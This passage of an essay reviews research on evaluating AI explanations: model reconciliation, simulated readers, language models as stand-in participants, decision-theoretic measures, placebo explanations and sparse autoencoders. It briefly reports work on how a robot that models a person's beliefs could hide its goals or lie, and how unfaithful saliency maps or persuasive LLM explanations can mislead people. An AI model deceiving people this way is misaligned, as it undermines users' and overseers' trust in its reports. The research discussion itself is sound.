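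A minimally complete explanation, like an abductive one, comes with a proof and contains nothing superfluous, but what counts as superfluous depends on the listener. Suppose Amina thinks the bank approves only people who have both a sufficient income and a guarantor. She needs one correction, that a good repayment history can replace the guarantor, and she can then see that her brother can withdraw. An applicant who already knew this would need no explanation. Although the bank's rule isn't a plan, Sreedharan and colleagues report that researchers have applied model reconciliation to logic programs too.

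This is much closer to Miller's account of how people explain things than the usual formal criteria are, because the explanation depends on what the listener believes and contrasts the plan with the alternatives they might have in mind. If the listener names an alternative, the explanation can be shorter, because it only has to show that the robot's plan is at least as good as that one.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the approach in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) with a simulated robot in a damaged building. A commander outside had an old map that didn't show where rubble now blocked the way or where new paths had opened.

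In the first study by Sreedharan and colleagues, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 plans by correcting the commander's map. The researchers told 12 of the participants to make sure the commander would see that each plan was correct and optimal, and this group mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten were also told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. Sreedharan and colleagues conclude that people often produce such explanations naturally. But participants mostly did so when asked to be brief, so the study shows that people can find the smallest explanation without showing that they would choose it unprompted. Many participants also added written comments, and some compared the plan's cost with that of an alternative.

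In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's plans were optimal or merely workable. They won 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and could buy an explanation for 5. Those who bought an explanation were right in the large majority of cases. This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group that judged the same plans without the option to buy explanations. After a complete explanation, the right answer was always "optimal", so people who just trusted the robot would have done well too. However, participants also tended to answer correctly when a partial explanation showed only that a plan would work, which blind trust would not explain.

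A robot can avoid explaining itself by doing what the person expects. The table shows what this cost on average in the second study.

| Robot's plan | Corrections needed | Cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Plan the commander expects | None | 16 |

The expected plan cost almost three times as much as the best one. Participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time, although the expected plan was already optimal on their own map. The theory assumes that people can work out the best plan for themselves, but these participants evidently couldn't or didn't want to risk it.

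The experiments also left out the hardest part of the problem. Chakraborti and colleagues knew what the commanders believed about the building because they had given the commanders the map, but a real robot would have to guess. Sreedharan and colleagues write that even a person who knew everything the robot knows might not draw the same conclusions, and that researchers are still far from modelling such limits accurately.

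### Letting response times choose the classifier

Developers can also use what they know about readers to decide which classifier to adopt in the first place. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, look for the model M that makes this product as large as possible:

*p(X | M) × p(M)*

The first factor is high if M fits the data X well. The second, p(M), is called a *prior* and expresses which models are preferred before seeing the data. Researchers who want understandable models usually choose a prior that favours a proxy for understandability, such as a small number of features. Lage and colleagues instead made p(M) depend on how quickly people can predict the model's output (forward simulation). The score for each case is a fixed maximum time minus the average time people take, and p(M) is proportional to the average score across cases.

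For example, if the maximum is 60 seconds, a decision tree that takes people 15 seconds scores 45 and one that takes them 25 seconds scores 35. The first factor treats all models above a chosen accuracy as about equally good, so if both trees are accurate enough, the quicker one ranks higher.

Running a user study on hundreds of models would be far too expensive, so the method works in a loop:

1. Train several hundred models and keep the accurate ones.
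2. Ask people to predict one model's outputs, and time them.
3. Estimate the times for the untested models from their similarity to the tested ones, with a margin of uncertainty for each.
4. Subtract each model's margin from its estimated time, and test the model with the lowest result.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, updating the estimates after every test.

Suppose the estimated response time is 15 seconds for one model, give or take 1, and 17 seconds for another, give or take 5. Subtracting the margins gives 14 and 12, so the researchers test the second model, whose response time is probably longer but might be much shorter. The response times help the researchers choose among existing models but don't affect how any model is trained.

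Lage and colleagues ran ten rounds with machine-learning researchers as participants, using decision trees that classified either mushrooms or people's incomes. Response times fell until they were about as short as those for the trees that scored best on standard proxies. Practice explains little of this, since someone who took the same quiz ten times became only about two seconds faster.

The loop arrived at a tree with the fewest branching points and the shortest paths for the mushroom dataset, and at one with the fewest features for the income dataset. A developer who had picked one proxy in advance could have been right about one dataset and wrong about the other. In simulations, a model that was best by one proxy sometimes ranked far down by another, and measuring the right quantity on a few cases worked better than measuring the wrong one on many. These results are a good reason to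 collect even a small amount of data from people.

In a pilot study with crowd workers, however, response times varied so much that the loop would not have been worth running. Lage and colleagues recommend working instead with the model's future users, who are likely to be more patient and to know the task better. A developer could also set p(M) without another study, using Lage and colleagues' later estimates of how much time new concepts and extra lines add, but only for similar readers and tasks.

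Speed is also a limited goal. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments on apartment prices, the people who were best at predicting the model were no better at using it. Nobody can follow a neural network step by step, so the loop would instead time people on small decision trees that imitate the network near each case. Lage and colleagues tried this only with proxies in place of people, and required each tree to match the network on 90% of the nearby test points. A loop that rewards quick answers could favour networks that simple trees can imitate over networks that are easy to understand.

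### Programs that reason like readers

More recent work simulates the steps people take to interpret an explanation. In *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 20 students thought aloud while predicting a classifier's outputs. Some students saw feature attributions that pointed towards one class or the other, and all of them roughly added up the bars on each side. Others saw only how important each feature was, and used this information in different ways. Some guessed the missing directions from earlier examples, some looked for earlier cases with similar values on the important features, and a few looked for patterns in the importance scores and ignored the data.

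The researchers wrote a program for each strategy. Most strategies rely on remembered examples, and their programs give an example more weight the more similar it is to the new case and the more recently the reader saw it. The weight is inversely proportional to the square root of the time since the reader saw the example. If two remembered wines of different classes are equally similar to a new one, but the reader saw one of them four times as long ago, the one seen earlier counts half as much. The program then gives the class of the one seen more recently a probability of 2/3.

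Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted the program to the answers of 335 people. The average accuracy of the simulated groups correlated almost perfectly with that of the real groups (0.988), but the program predicted individuals' answers much less well. Judging from the reported errors, it typically gave a probability of about 63% to the answer a person actually chose when there was no explanation, 68% with importance scores and 73% with directed attributions. A coin toss would give 50%, and the best of three standard machine-learning methods gave 56%, 55% and 65% in the same conditions. The program also has more adjustable settings than those methods, and after a usual statistical penalty for this, two of the three fitted the answers to directed attributions better.

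The program's main advantage is that it can suggest why an explanation fails. In the sessions with importance scores, 22% to 35% of participants answered as if they were ignoring the scores. With directed attributions, everyone who wasn't guessing seemed to add them up. A designer could respond by always showing the direction. A low value for the participants' average score would only have shown that something was wrong.

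In *Rules or Weights?*, the same team simulated readers of decision trees and of weights, and let the program choose between strategies by their value:

*value = chance of being right − γ × expected time*

The number γ sets how much each second counts against a strategy. If a second counts as much as one percentage point of accuracy, a strategy that takes two seconds longer has to be more than two points more accurate to be worth using. This could explain why simulated readers who had learned both formats mostly used the tree to classify wines, even though the weights were slightly more accurate. The tree took 9.1 seconds and the weights took 11.1.

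Simulated accuracy correlated with people's accuracy at 0.91 for forward simulation, but at only 0.72 when the task was to alter a case to change the classifier's output. In that harder task, simulated readers of trees often repeated a change they had made recently, which was the least successful strategy. Amina's question about her brother is of this harder kind, so simulations are less reliable for the question she would most need them for.

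All these correlations measure how well a program reproduces the behaviour of people whose answers determined its settings. They don't show that it can predict how people will respond to a new kind of explanation, which is what a developer would need it to do. Bin Rawshan and colleagues used their program to make such predictions. For example, as the number of features grew from one to nine, simulated readers without an explanation did worse, while those with directed attributions did better. If real readers behaved the same way, that would be evidence against the assumption that shorter explanations are always easier. The team calls these results hypotheses and insists that they be followed by studies with people.

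### Language models as stand-in participants

A language model can take part in a user study without anyone having to work out how readers think. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) had seven language models repeat an experiment that compared causal explanations with counterfactual ones, which describe a change that would have led to a different output. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but the results depended on the model and on whether it had access to its earlier answers.

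Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tried 14 models on adapted versions of five studies. They don't expect a model's scores to match people's scores, only to put the explanations in the same order. They compare this to two badly adjusted thermometers, which can still show which of two rooms is warmer. The order is certain to survive if this condition holds:

*difference between the model's two errors < difference between the two human averages*

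In one of the studies, people learned to judge whether drivers were over the alcohol limit. They got 63.6% of the answers right after counterfactual explanations and 61.4% after causal ones. If a language model standing in for people scored 20 points too high on both, the order would stay the same. If it scored 20 points too high on the counterfactual ones and 23 on the causal ones, its scores would be 83.6% and 84.4%, and the order would be reversed. Stand-ins are therefore most reliable when one explanation is much better than another. Researchers most need a study when two explanations are close, but then a small difference in the errors can make the worse one score higher.

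The results fit this. The models' rankings agreed with people's overall, but the agreement was uncertain for many models in one study where the human averages were close together. Healthcare professionals in that study had used three kinds of explanation to improve a classifier. Twelve of the 14 models produced a ranking that agreed at least partly with the human one, but Kenny and colleagues could rule out random variation in the model's answers as the cause of the agreement for only five models. A random ranking of three items would agree at least partly half the time. The analysis also treats the human ranking as certain, although another group of people might have produced a different one.

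A language model's training data may also contain the answers. Kenny and colleagues replaced the alcohol data with made-up data because the real formula is well known and was probably in the models' training data. The published studies could have been there too, which would give the models an advantage they won't have with a new explanation method.

Research outside XAI gives similar reasons for caution. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) tested models on a task in which people rate the accuracy of news headlines. Some models reproduced the direction of the effects seen in people, but not necessarily their size or how much they varied between groups. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users of AI agents with real users from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found the simulated users unreliable.

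*ConSim* (2025) uses language models as stand-ins for people to compare concept-based explanations, and presents the results as a reason to invest in studies with people rather than a replacement for them. This seems sensible. If one of twenty designs does far worse than the rest when tested with a stand-in, a researcher can reasonably drop it and spend the participant budget on the others.

### What if the model of the reader is wrong?

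Each of these methods needs data about a particular audience. The simulated readers in *CoAX* use strategies that the researchers observed in university students, and their settings come from online participants who had passed a comprehension test. A third of the people recruited for that study failed the test, as did almost half of those recruited for *Rules or Weights?*. An explanation that works for these simulated readers may not work for a loan applicant who would have failed the test.

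A mental model is especially hard to observe, and mistakes about it can be serious. Suppose the bank assumes Amina already knows that a good repayment history can replace a guarantor. The smallest correction would then leave out the one fact she needs. Her abductive explanations don't depend on what she believes, so they can't fail in this way, though she may still misread them. The bank could ask her what she thinks the rule is, assume she believes what most applicants do, or give a longer explanation that corrects several common mistakes. The longer explanation is probably the safest option when asking is impractical, but it loses some of the brevity that made the approach attractive.

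A good model of the reader can also help someone deceive. Sreedharan and colleagues devote a chapter to how a robot that knows a person's mental model could hide its goals or lie. Yang and colleagues' theory doesn't require a saliency map to be faithful, so it implies that a company could make readers believe almost anything about a classifier's output by showing them the map they would have drawn for it.

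Model reconciliation offers some protection, because every correction must match the robot's own description of the task. The other methods could adopt a similar rule and use the model of the reader only to choose among explanations that have already passed a formal test. Both of Amina's abductive explanations would pass, so a bank that knew she was wondering about her brother could choose the one that doesn't mention him.

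## How can one measure whether an explanation improves decisions?

People can understand an explanation well and still make no better decisions, as the apartment-price experiments showed, so researchers have to measure decisions to find out whether an explanation is useful. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose doing this with decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. They ask how much anyone could gain from the available information, how much of it people already use, and how much an explanation changes what they do.

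### Putting a score on a decision

Guo and colleagues start from a *decision task*, which consists of the possible actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and a score for each combination of action and state. The decision-maker chooses an action without knowing the true state.

In their example, a doctor has to decide whether a patient needs a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, and a needless one scores 0. Not doing a biopsy scores 0.5 whether or not the patient has the disease, because nobody finds out.

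Suppose 30% of patients have the disease. A doctor who knew nothing else would score 0.3 on average by ordering a biopsy for everyone and 0.5 by never ordering one, so the best policy would be never to order one.

Now suppose that the X-ray of 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones shows a certain sign. Among 100 patients, 24 ill and 7 healthy ones have it. Someone with the sign is ill with a probability of 24/31, or 77%, so a biopsy is worth 0.77 on average, which is better than 0.5. Without the sign, the probability is only 6/69, or 9%, and it is better to do nothing. A doctor who follows this rule scores:

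*(24 × 1 + 7 × 0 + 69 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.585*

The increase of 0.085, from 0.5 to 0.585, is the *theoretical value of explanation*. It measures how much a perfect decision-maker gains from information about individual patients. The name is a little misleading, since the calculation doesn't involve an explanation. Guo and colleagues see this as an advantage, because researchers can find out whether a task leaves room for improvement before they design an explanation for it. If the sign were equally common in ill and healthy patients, the value would be 0, and pointing the sign out to doctors could not help them choose whom to test.

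The result also depends on the scores. For a disease that is deadly unless doctors catch it, doing nothing might deserve a score of only 0.05. It would then be best to order a biopsy even for patients without the sign, since 9% of them are ill, so the sign would be worthless. If researchers aren't sure of the right scores, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for a range of scores and reporting the worst case. But if the range includes every possible set of scores, the worst case for this sign is 0, so someone still has to decide which scores are reasonable.

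Using real hospital records and chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues estimated a theoretical value of about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without any patient information. Such estimates are harder for images than for a single sign because every X-ray is different, so a program could memorise which ones belonged to ill patients and appear perfect. To avoid this, they sorted similar X-rays into groups and rejected any grouping that worked much worse on patients it wasn't fitted to. A doctor looking at the original X-ray may see details lost in the grouping, in which case the estimated ceiling is too low.

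### Why a perfect decision-maker needs no explanation

The 0.585 is the score of an *ideal Bayesian agent*. This imaginary decision-maker knows how often each combination of inputs, predictions and states occurs, draws the right conclusions from what it sees, and picks the action with the highest expected score. Guo and colleagues prove that such an agent gains nothing from an explanation computed from the inputs and the prediction.

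The best score the agent can achieve is the same with and without the explanation. Having the explanation can't lower that score, because the agent can ignore it. It can't raise the score either, because the explanation is computed from the inputs and the prediction, and an agent that has both can do the computation itself. For the same reason, an agent that has all the model's inputs gains nothing from the prediction.

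This applies to saliency maps, SHAP scores and abductive explanations. The ideal agent could work out from Amina's file that her income and repayment history guarantee her approval, so it learns nothing new from a proof of this. If explanations help people, it must be because people have limits that the agent doesn't.

Guo and colleagues describe several such limits. Some people perceive the inputs poorly, like a doctor who overlooks a faint sign on an X-ray. Others judge the probabilities correctly but don't choose the best action, perhaps because they are short of time. Not knowing the model is also a limit, and surely the most common one for loan applicants. But people who know nothing about either the task or the AI's reliability have no basis for judging an explanation. They can benefit only if it directly gives them information about the state, such as the probability that the AI is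 right.

The theorem assumes that the decision-maker has all the model's inputs. If a model used a blood test that the doctor hasn't seen, an explanation that mentions the result would help even a perfect doctor. The doctor may also know things that the model doesn't, such as how the patient looks. To check for this, Guo and colleagues give the ideal agent the doctor's decisions as well as the model's inputs. If the agent's score goes up, the doctor knows something that isn't in those inputs, and the ceiling has to be raised.

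### What people know already, and what they gain

An explanation can't add much if people already use the information it points to. Suppose doctors notice the sign in only half of the patients who have it, and order a biopsy whenever they do. Among 200 patients, they biopsy 24 who are ill and 7 who are healthy, which gives an average score of 0.5425. The doctors have achieved half of the possible gain of 0.085 without an explanation. The other half, 0.0425, is the *human-complementary value of explanation*, and researchers can estimate it by collecting decisions from doctors who haven't seen explanations.

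The *behavioural value of explanation* is the difference an explanation makes to real people's average score. To measure it, researchers randomly assign some people to see the inputs, the prediction and the explanation, and others to see only the inputs and the prediction, then subtract the second group's average score from the first's. In the biopsy example, a behavioural value of 0.02 would not be negligible, because it would be about a quarter of the theoretical value and almost half of what the doctors still had to gain.

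Hullman's blog post about this work, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, recommends calculating the theoretical and complementary values first and running the experiment only if both are high. This would spare researchers some expensive experiments that are unlikely to show anything.

No one can score more than 0.585, but the 0.085 limit on gains applies only to people who start at 0.5 or higher. Doctors who ordered a biopsy for everyone would score 0.3 and could gain up to 0.285. Guo and colleagues regard such large gains as a sign of poor task design, because just telling people how common the disease is would have helped them.

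The complementary value can also understate how much an explanation would help, because it measures how informative people's decisions are, not how good they are. Suppose doctors got the rule backwards and ordered biopsies only for patients without the sign. They would score 0.215, but an ideal agent could reverse their decisions and score 0.585. The complementary value would therefore be 0, even though these doctors badly need an explanation. This example is extreme, but people do misuse good information, so a low complementary value doesn't prove that an explanation would be useless to them.

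### Old experiments with new ceilings

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two published experiments in this way. In one, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The table shows how much more accurate participants were with an explanation than with the AI's prediction alone.

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap of the words that influenced the AI | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
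| Similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Heatmap of random words | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

Decisions made without an explanation captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value, which left plenty of room for improvement. But highlighting random words was almost as good as highlighting the right ones, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Random highlights show nothing about how the AI reached its answer, so they may have helped by making people more willing to follow the AI. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) point out that in this and several similar studies the AI was far better than the people, so even blind trust would have improved their results.

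In the other experiment, by Bansal and others, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. None of the four kinds of explanation helped noticeably, with effects ranging from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.01 compared with showing the AI's confidence. Guo and colleagues calculated that nearly all of these explanations contained almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and say that their framework would have predicted the result. This is weak evidence because the result was already known, but other researchers could easily test the framework by publishing their predictions before running a study.

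Guo and colleagues also tried the framework on an audit. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another without them. The task was to tell which model had produced a given text, using short descriptions of features that a sparse autoencoder had found in the model. The theoretical value stopped rising after three features. The measured gain in accuracy was 0.00 with one or two features and reached 0.04 with five, far below the theoretical ceiling.

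In this audit, another language model, Qwen3-14B, took the place of human auditors and read descriptions it had written itself. It was told to act as a security analyst only when it received the features, so its instructions also differed between conditions. This probably made little difference, because it did no better with one feature than with none. Still, the 0.04 measures how one language model used its own descriptions, and human auditors might do better or worse.

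### Explanations that explain nothing

The random heatmap in the hotel experiment was a placebo explanation. Without it, Lai and Tan's results would have looked like clear evidence that people benefit from knowing which words the AI relied on.

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) ran a larger experiment with a placebo. Their 796 participants compared pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices and chose the one they thought would be more accurate in the real world. One model had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings. The researchers tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was the correct choice.

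Participants saw bar charts of each feature's importance. Some charts showed SHAP scores, and others showed the weights of a linear model, either ridge or lasso. The placebo group saw random bars. Half the participants saw data with 19 numerical features, and the rest saw a sparser version with eight more features, most of them categorical.

| Bars on the chart | Correct, 19 features | Correct, sparse data | Correct overall |
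|---|---|---|---|
| Random (placebo) | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge weights | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso weights | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

On the sparse data, SHAP beats the placebo by only 9 percentage points, although it seems to beat guessing by almost 20. Dinu and colleagues suspect that the placebo group, who saw random bars, chose whichever model showed the smaller error on the listing they saw. That choice would have been right in six out of ten comparisons on the sparse data and five out of ten on the other data, very close to the placebo group's scores. People who saw the ridge weights did worse than the placebo group on the sparse data, even though those weights were the model itself.

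Dinu and colleagues had no group without an explanation, so they can't say whether random bars are better or worse than nothing. A trial that compares no explanation, a random one and a real one can separate the effects. In the hotel experiment, the real heatmap gained 0.10 over no explanation, but only 0.03 over the random one. The 0.03 is the best estimate of what the heatmap's content contributed, and the other 0.07 seems to come from having any heatmap at all. The placebo has to be believable, because readers who notice that it is nonsense may start to distrust the AI, which would make the real explanation look better than it is.

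### A real decision, not a stand-in

Many studies replace the decision with a *proxy task*, usually forward simulation. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether proxy tasks give the same results as the real task.

The experiment used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. For the proxy task, 183 people predicted whether the AI would say that fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on the plate. For the real task, 102 other people decided with the AI's help whether fat exceeded that share. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

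In the proxy task, people predicted the AI equally well with both kinds of explanation, and 62% preferred the similar meals, so a designer would probably have chosen those. In the real task, 63% preferred the list of ingredients, and more people trusted it and found it helpful. But when the AI was wrong, people shown the list answered only 48% of the questions correctly, compared with 63% for people shown the similar meals. So the proxy task didn't predict what people would prefer in the real task, and their preferences there didn't show which explanation led to better answers when the AI was wrong.

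Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI, but they can judge a meal after a glance at the AI's answer. When the researchers asked 11 people to think aloud during the real task, most preferred the similar meals, as in the proxy task. Talking about an explanation apparently makes people pay more attention to it. The same problem could affect *CoAX*, which also relied on people thinking aloud.

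More recent studies also found that people's opinions of explanations don't always match their behaviour. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed explanations of an AI's advice, but the explanations changed neither how much of the advice they accepted nor how confident they were. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the explanation instead of the shift plan, so it may have replaced their own checking. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model made people rely more on the AI's predictions without making them more accurate. Fewer people outperformed the AI when the explanations were persuasive than when they were neutral or absent.

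### How many people a trial needs

In the real food task, people got 46% of the answers right without the AI, 68% with its recommendations and 74% with recommendations and explanations. Suppose a researcher wants to repeat the comparison between 68% and 74%, with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The standard formula for the number of decisions in each group is:

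*n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, and 7.85 comes from the 80% power and the 5% significance level. The formula gives 7.85 × (0.2176 + 0.1924) / 0.0036, or about 894 decisions per group. If each person makes 24 decisions, 38 people per group would seem to be enough.

However, some people are better at the task than others, so 24 answers from one person give less information than one answer each from 24 people. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (24 − 1) × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person. Even a ρ of 0.05 more than doubles the number of people needed, to 81 per group. To also distinguish a real explanation from a placebo when the difference is three percentage points, the researcher needs more than 300 people per group.

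Buçinca and colleagues had 65 people in the group with explanations and only 19 in the group with recommendations alone. Their test of the difference between 68% and 74% also appears to have treated all 2,016 answers as independent, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. They repeated the experiment with the same main results, which is reassuring. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trial on a more suitable scale, in which 1,277 people judged whether texts were written by a human or an AI. They were randomly assigned to seven groups, one of which saw no explanations. The analysis allowed for differences between people and between texts.

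### What the experiments add up to

Most experiments are too small to settle much alone, so researchers combine them in meta-analyses. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. An experiment can contribute several effect sizes if it has several groups or measures. Of the 370 effect sizes, 142 (38%) came from people who had received an explanation. Guo and colleagues cite this meta-analysis but describe it slightly inaccurately, as covering 370 studies, about half of them with explanations.

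The table gives the average effects in standard deviations. A negative number means that people working with the AI did worse. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of people alone and AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| All effect sizes | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| With an explanation | 0.62 | −0.25 |
| Without an explanation | 0.65 | −0.21 |

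People made better decisions with AI than without it, but on average the two together did worse than whichever was better alone. Explanations made almost no difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might put less effort into studying them. Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. In one set of experiments, people recognised 81% of birds, the AI 73%, and both together 90%. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and both together only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

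This doesn't show that explanations have no behavioural value, because the studies with explanations may also have had harder tasks or weaker AI, or differed in other ways. A fairer test compares people who get an explanation with people in the same experiment who get only the prediction. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* cites a meta-analysis by Schemmer and others of such comparisons, which also found that explanations based on features or rules often add nothing.

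Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, found that only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback to participants on whether they had been right. They reanalysed the data, again comparing people who worked with the AI against the better of the two alone. With explanations but no feedback, the effect was −0.31. With both, it was 0.30, although the uncertainty range includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

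This makes sense in terms of the ideal agent, which knows how often the AI is right in each kind of case. People can learn how often only from experience, and an explanation can help them recognise which kind of case they are looking at. But none of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so the difference could have other causes. Giving feedback to a random half of the participants would be an easy way to test whether feedback is responsible.

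*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer meta-analysis of generative AI, found a more favourable result for explanations. This time, people improved more over working alone if the AI explained its output. AI agents found and read the studies, and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the comparison involving explanations was exploratory and doesn't establish a cause. They also made many such comparisons without correcting for how many they made. A chatbot's explanation may also contain facts and arguments that help with the task, whether or not it describes how the chatbot arrived at its answer.

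### Does a useful explanation have to be checkable?

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer, and that so many explanations fail because they don't allow this. Suppose an AI says that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, people have to solve the maze themselves or trust the AI. If the AI draws the path, they can check it quickly and only need to solve the mazes that the AI got wrong. Many problems in computer science are also hard to solve but easy to check once someone supplies a solution. However, a drawn path can only confirm that there is a way through the maze, because if it runs through a wall, another route may still exist.

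Most explanations can't be checked like this. If an AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend and lists the features behind its prediction, a judge learns how the AI reached the prediction but not whether it is right. Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tasks from published experiments and judged that explanations let people verify the answer in five of them. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it was also true when people worked with the AI without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable when the results were already known.

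Guo and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without revealing the answer, because it can help people get more out of the inputs or warn them that the AI is unreliable. The biopsy example supports them. An explanation that points out the sign improves doctors' decisions but doesn't let them verify the disease, since 7 of the 31 patients with the sign are healthy. Fok and Weld, who say that verification is a matter of degree, could answer that the sign partly verifies the AI's advice. But if everything that changes the odds counts as verification, the theory reduces to little more than the claim that useful explanations are informative.

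They also disagree partly because they use different standards. Lai and Tan's hotel experiment fails by Fok and Weld's standard, because people with explanations didn't outperform the AI, but succeeds by Guo and colleagues' standard, because those people did outperform people without explanations. Fok and Weld's stricter standard is appropriate where an organisation could let the AI decide. Where the law or safety requires a human decision, it makes more sense to ask whether people decide better than they would without explanations. Fok and Weld's theory still seems a good practical guide, since explanations that people could check have the best record so far.

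Whether a formal explanation improves a decision depends on what the reader has to decide. A loan officer wants to know whether Amina will repay, which the officer can't verify from an abductive explanation. Amina wants to know whether the classifier would still approve her without her brother, which she can learn from the proof. Formal guarantees should therefore be most useful for decisions about the model itself, including those that auditors and developers make. Fok and Weld leave auditing and debugging out of their theory, and accept that faithful explanations may well help with both.

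### Aims that don't show up in the score

Everything so far assumes that someone can define a good decision and score it. The usual score is accuracy, but there are others. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) had 48 people make parole decisions alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus explanations based on definitions of fairness. It measured both the quality and the fairness of their decisions. Guo and colleagues' framework can handle this if the score includes fairness, but then someone has to decide how much accuracy a given improvement in fairness is worth.

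Other aims are harder to include. A commenter on *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* pointed out that a radiologist may be legally responsible for a diagnosis, and that "the machine said so" is a poor defence. The radiologist could reasonably refuse to use an accurate AI that gives no reasons. A somewhat less accurate one that they could review might do more good, because they would use it. An experiment that assigns people to use the AI would not measure this benefit.

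Another reader argued that using a black box to make decisions about people fails to respect them, and that they might be owed an explanation even if it lowers the score. In this reader's example, an AI recommends refusing a loan because the applicant is transgender and therefore has less job security. A loan officer who sees the explanation might approve the loan on principle. If the score counts only repayments, the explanation may have lowered the decision's score, but most people would say it exposed a fault in the score.

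Hullman agreed that a full account should cover cases in which researchers have chosen the wrong score. But she doubted that such cases excuse most vague XAI papers, in which she thought researchers struggle to state a clear goal even when the task has one. Both points seem right. A bank that explains decisions so that its officers make fewer mistakes should measure those mistakes. If it also wants officers to notice unacceptable reasons, it can include some cases with such reasons in the trial and count how many the officers catch.

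## Can people understand what researchers find inside neural networks?

Abductive explanations and feature attributions relate a model's output to its input, while researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computation in between. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every number in it and calculate how it produces each output. But Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that people can know all these facts without understanding the principles behind the network's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for a simpler account that is true of the network and that people can follow. They can test mathematically whether the account is true, but they need experiments to find out whether people can follow it.

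### Splitting a network's activity into features

A neural network consists of many simple units, often called neurons, arranged in layers. For each input, every unit computes a number, its *activation*. One unit may respond to several unrelated things, such as fur and wheels, and one concept may be spread over many units. This makes networks much harder to understand than if each unit stood for one thing.

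A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to untangle this. It converts the activations in a layer into a longer list of features, then rebuilds the original activations from those features. Training makes this total as small as possible:

*squared error of the rebuilt activations + λ × sum of the feature activations*

The first part makes the features preserve the information in the layer. The second penalizes using many features at once, and the number λ sets the balance between the two.

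Each feature has a *direction*, a fixed pattern of activations across the units. Suppose a layer has two units, both with an activation of 2, and all directions have a length of 1. The autoencoder could use one feature for each unit, each with an activation of 2, for a sum of 4. A single feature that points diagonally between the units would need an activation of only 2.8. If the units are often active together, training will therefore favour the diagonal feature.

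To name a feature, researchers usually look at the inputs that activate it most strongly. If these are "mortgage", "overdraft" and "interest rate", they might call it "banking". The name is a guess from a few examples. The training also doesn't ensure that the network uses the feature for anything. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, casts doubt on how useful these features are for locating known causal variables.

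### Testing whether a simple account is true

Geiger and colleagues define what it means for a simple account to match a network. Suppose the bank's loan classifier is a tiny neural network. Its inputs are income (x₁), repayment history (x₂) and guarantor (x₃), each 1 or 0, and it has two units in between:

*h₁ = x₂ + x₃*
*h₂ = x₂ + x₃ − 1, or 0 if this is negative*

The network approves the loan if x₁ + h₁ − h₂ is at least 2, which is exactly the loan rule. For Amina, who has everything, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so the total is 1 + 2 − 1 = 2.

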